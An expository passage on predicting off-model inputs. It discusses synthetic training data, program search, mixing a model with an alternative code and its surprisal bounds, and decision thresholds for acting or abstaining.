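Developers can widen what a learner is able to predict by training it on data from simple programs, such as repeated blocks, sorted lists and sums. This can help even though, in classical information theory, applying a fixed rule to data cannot add information. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games without any human games, using only short rules and a short training procedure. They argue that a learner with limited computing power cannot work out all the consequences of the rules when it needs them, so it benefits from storing some in its parameters.

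They also expect a network to reuse what it learns from one kind of data on another, but they caution that learning more structure does not guarantee success on a particular task. The benefit can be narrow. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on random programs, and it did well on synthetic sequences but almost never reproduced a real one, perhaps because the programs themselves had a limited range of patterns.

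Targeted data may work better. Wei, Du and colleagues got better results on complex instructions from 4,000 synthetic tasks that combined familiar skills than from 52,000 general instructions. Synthetic data could also restore patterns that a filter has removed. In the web filter example, replacing 1% of the training data with synthetic repetitive text would shrink the gap between training and use from 95-fold to about fivefold. But more data cannot overcome some limits of an architecture, such as a ReLU network's inability to continue a sine wave indefinitely.

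In theory, synthetic data does little harm on ordinary inputs. If one training document in ten is synthetic and the model matches the mixture exactly, each ordinary document keeps at least nine-tenths of its probability, a loss of at most 0.15 bits per document, whatever its length. But real models have limited size and training time, and with a fixed budget, a tenth of the training no longer goes to ordinary text. A larger model could make up for this, but it needs more computation on every input, including those without the new pattern. Extra parameters can also bring little benefit for their number, as with the tables that Kocur added to Transformers.

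A wider class can also make a learner less reliable, because it contains more rules that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. In Aaronson, Lee and Li's census test, for example, the model with the most columns did much worse in Texas than models with fewer.

### Writing and running code

A model that can write and run code can use any program that it finds and that finishes in time. This class of programs is much larger than the class a network can compute in a single pass. One line of code computes parity for strings of any length, and GPT-6 Astra's maze solver for ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can write programs for rules nobody has told it.

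Finding the right program usually takes the most work. There are 2ᴸ possible programs of L bits, so each additional bit doubles the number to try. At a billion programs per second, trying every 40-bit program takes about 18 minutes, and trying every 80-bit program takes 38 million years. Language models avoid most of this work by proposing likely programs first, but which programs seem likely depends on their training. Yoran and colleagues' general models, for example, mostly copied real data into their programs instead of finding a shorter rule.

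A large search also finds patterns that aren't there. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so if their outputs behave like random guesses, about one of them will match any given twenty tosses of a fair coin. The remedy, as Silva suggests, is to check the program on symbols that weren't used in the search. A false match has only a one-in-a-million chance of predicting the next twenty tosses as well.

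The model must also recognise when to use code. If it uses code for nine parity questions out of ten and guesses the tenth, its average loss falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1 bits. It then reaches 20 excess bits after about 200 answers instead of 20. It could search for a program on every input, but it would then use computing time on many inputs that follow no simple rule.

### Mixing in an alternative code

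A cheaper approach is to keep the existing model and mix in an alternative code chosen in advance. If p is the model, q is the alternative code and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the mixture gives an input x the probability

r(x) = (1 − w) p(x) + w q(x).

Neither term can be negative, so r(x) is at least as large as each of them. Taking minus log₂ of both sides gives two limits on the surprisal of x under the mixture:

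- It is at most −log₂(1 − w) bits above the surprisal under p.
- It is at most −log₂ w bits above the surprisal under q.

Both limits hold for every input, with no assumption about where the inputs come from. Small weights make the protection very cheap:

| Weight of the alternative code | Most bits lost relative to the model | Most bits lost relative to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
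| 1/16 | 0.093 | 4 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 0.0000014 | 20 |

With a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture greatly shortens the encoding of several inputs that are far off-model:

| Input | Bits under the model | Bits under the alternative | Bits under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating string of 1,000 symbols | 1,000 | 12 | At most 22 |
| Sorted list of 1,000 items | 8,529 | 1 | 11 |
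| Ten sensors with the same reading | 100 | 11 | 21 |
| All 100 traffic signals dark | 1,329 | 17 | 27 |

A learner that picks one of the two models at random does worse on average than one that mixes their probabilities. If one model gives the next symbol a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, a learner that picks between them with a fair coin loses 1.74 bits on average. A learner that mixes them equally gives the symbol a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit.

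The weights have to apply to the whole input, which means updating them after each symbol in proportion to the probability each model gave that symbol. On the alternating string, if the alternative is strict alternation, its weight equals the model's after about ten symbols. A common mistake is to mix the two predictions with the same weights at every symbol. This gives the correct next symbol in that string a probability of only about 0.5005, even if the alternative gives it probability 1, and the whole string still takes about 999 bits.

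Some inputs begin normally and become regular later, such as an email with a long table at the end. The alternative code may fit the first part so badly that its weight is negligible when the table begins. The learner can instead include mixtures that use p up to some point and q after it. If there are 1,000 possible points and the learner gives them equal weight, this adds about 10 bits to the code length of any input that switches.

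A developer who knows roughly how often the alternative pattern occurs should set w close to that share. Setting it ten times too low adds up to 3.3 bits to each input that the alternative describes best. If the developer has no estimate, 1/1,024 is a reasonable choice. The mixture then saves bits overall if it saves 20 bits on more than about one input in 14,000, not counting the time it takes to run q.

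Once a learner includes q in its mixture at a weight of 1/1,024, no input can have more than 10 excess bits relative to q, so the deployment rate measured with q at a threshold of 20 bits is zero. The learner can still have off-model inputs. For example, a mixture with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code still misses the repetition in a random 100-bit block repeated ten times. Testers therefore need an alternative code other than the one the developers mixed in.

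### From a better probability to a better action

Assigning a higher probability to an input does not by itself make a program handle it better. The mixture reduces the surprisal of a sorted list from 8,529 bits to 11, but a Quicksort that takes the first item as its pivot is just as slow on that list as before. The program has to use the new information, for instance by checking whether a list is already in order, which takes 999 comparisons.

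Small probabilities change an action only if the stakes are high enough. If a car can prevent a collision by braking, and a collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake when the probability of a collision is above 1 in 100. Giving a weight of 1/1,024 to an unusual pedestrian path that leads to a collision makes no difference at first. If each new observation is four times as likely on that path as on the others, two observations raise its probability to about 1 in 65, and the car should brake. But if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a stop, the initial weight alone would make the car brake for every pedestrian. The weight must then be a realistic estimate, because a value chosen for convenience would make the car undrivable.

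Surprisal also counts details that don't matter for the decision. Grünwald and van Ommen's curve-fitting learner did well on surprisal, but its predictions had large squared errors. Choosing a single answer can also hurt performance. The weighted majority method with fixed choices may make up to 2.41 times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term for the number of experts, whereas the bound for mixed probabilities has no such multiple.

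### When to abstain

A system can sometimes pass an input to a person or a safer procedure instead of acting on it. If a wrong answer loses 100 points and a referral loses 5, the system should refer any input on which its chance of error is above 5%. This rule is unreliable for off-model inputs, because the model's estimate of its chance of error may be far too low.

Excess bits provide a separate warning. If the alternative code has a weight of 1/1,024 and an input has d excess bits, the odds in favour of the alternative are 2ᵈ to 1,023. With 20 excess bits, they are about 1,000 to 1. The right response then depends on what the alternative can predict. On the alternating string, the alternative code predicts the next symbol with near certainty, so the learner should use that prediction. When ten sensors return the same idle value, the alternative code identifies a fault but gives no information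 about the true readings, so the system should abstain.

The threshold also has to suit the volume of use. If the model is right about ordinary inputs, at most one in a million will have 20 or more excess bits, so a service with a billion inputs a day could refer up to about 1,000 ordinary inputs daily. If one input in ten million were off-model, there would be 100 real cases a day, and false alarms could outnumber them ten to one. Raising the threshold to 30 bits would limit false alarms to about one a day but would miss any off-model input with 20 to 30 excess bits.

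Abstaining works well in eye screening, where a clinic can retake a blurred photograph or send the patient to a specialist. It is harder for a car to abstain, because stopping is also an action and may block the road. The loss from a referral can also change during the day. Suppose an error at a dark traffic signal carries a loss of 100 units and the car has a 10% chance of error, so going ahead has an expected loss of 10 units. When staff are free and a referral carries a loss of 5 units, the car should ask for help. If a power cut creates a queue that raises the loss from a referral to 20 units, the car should ask only when its chance of error is above 20%.
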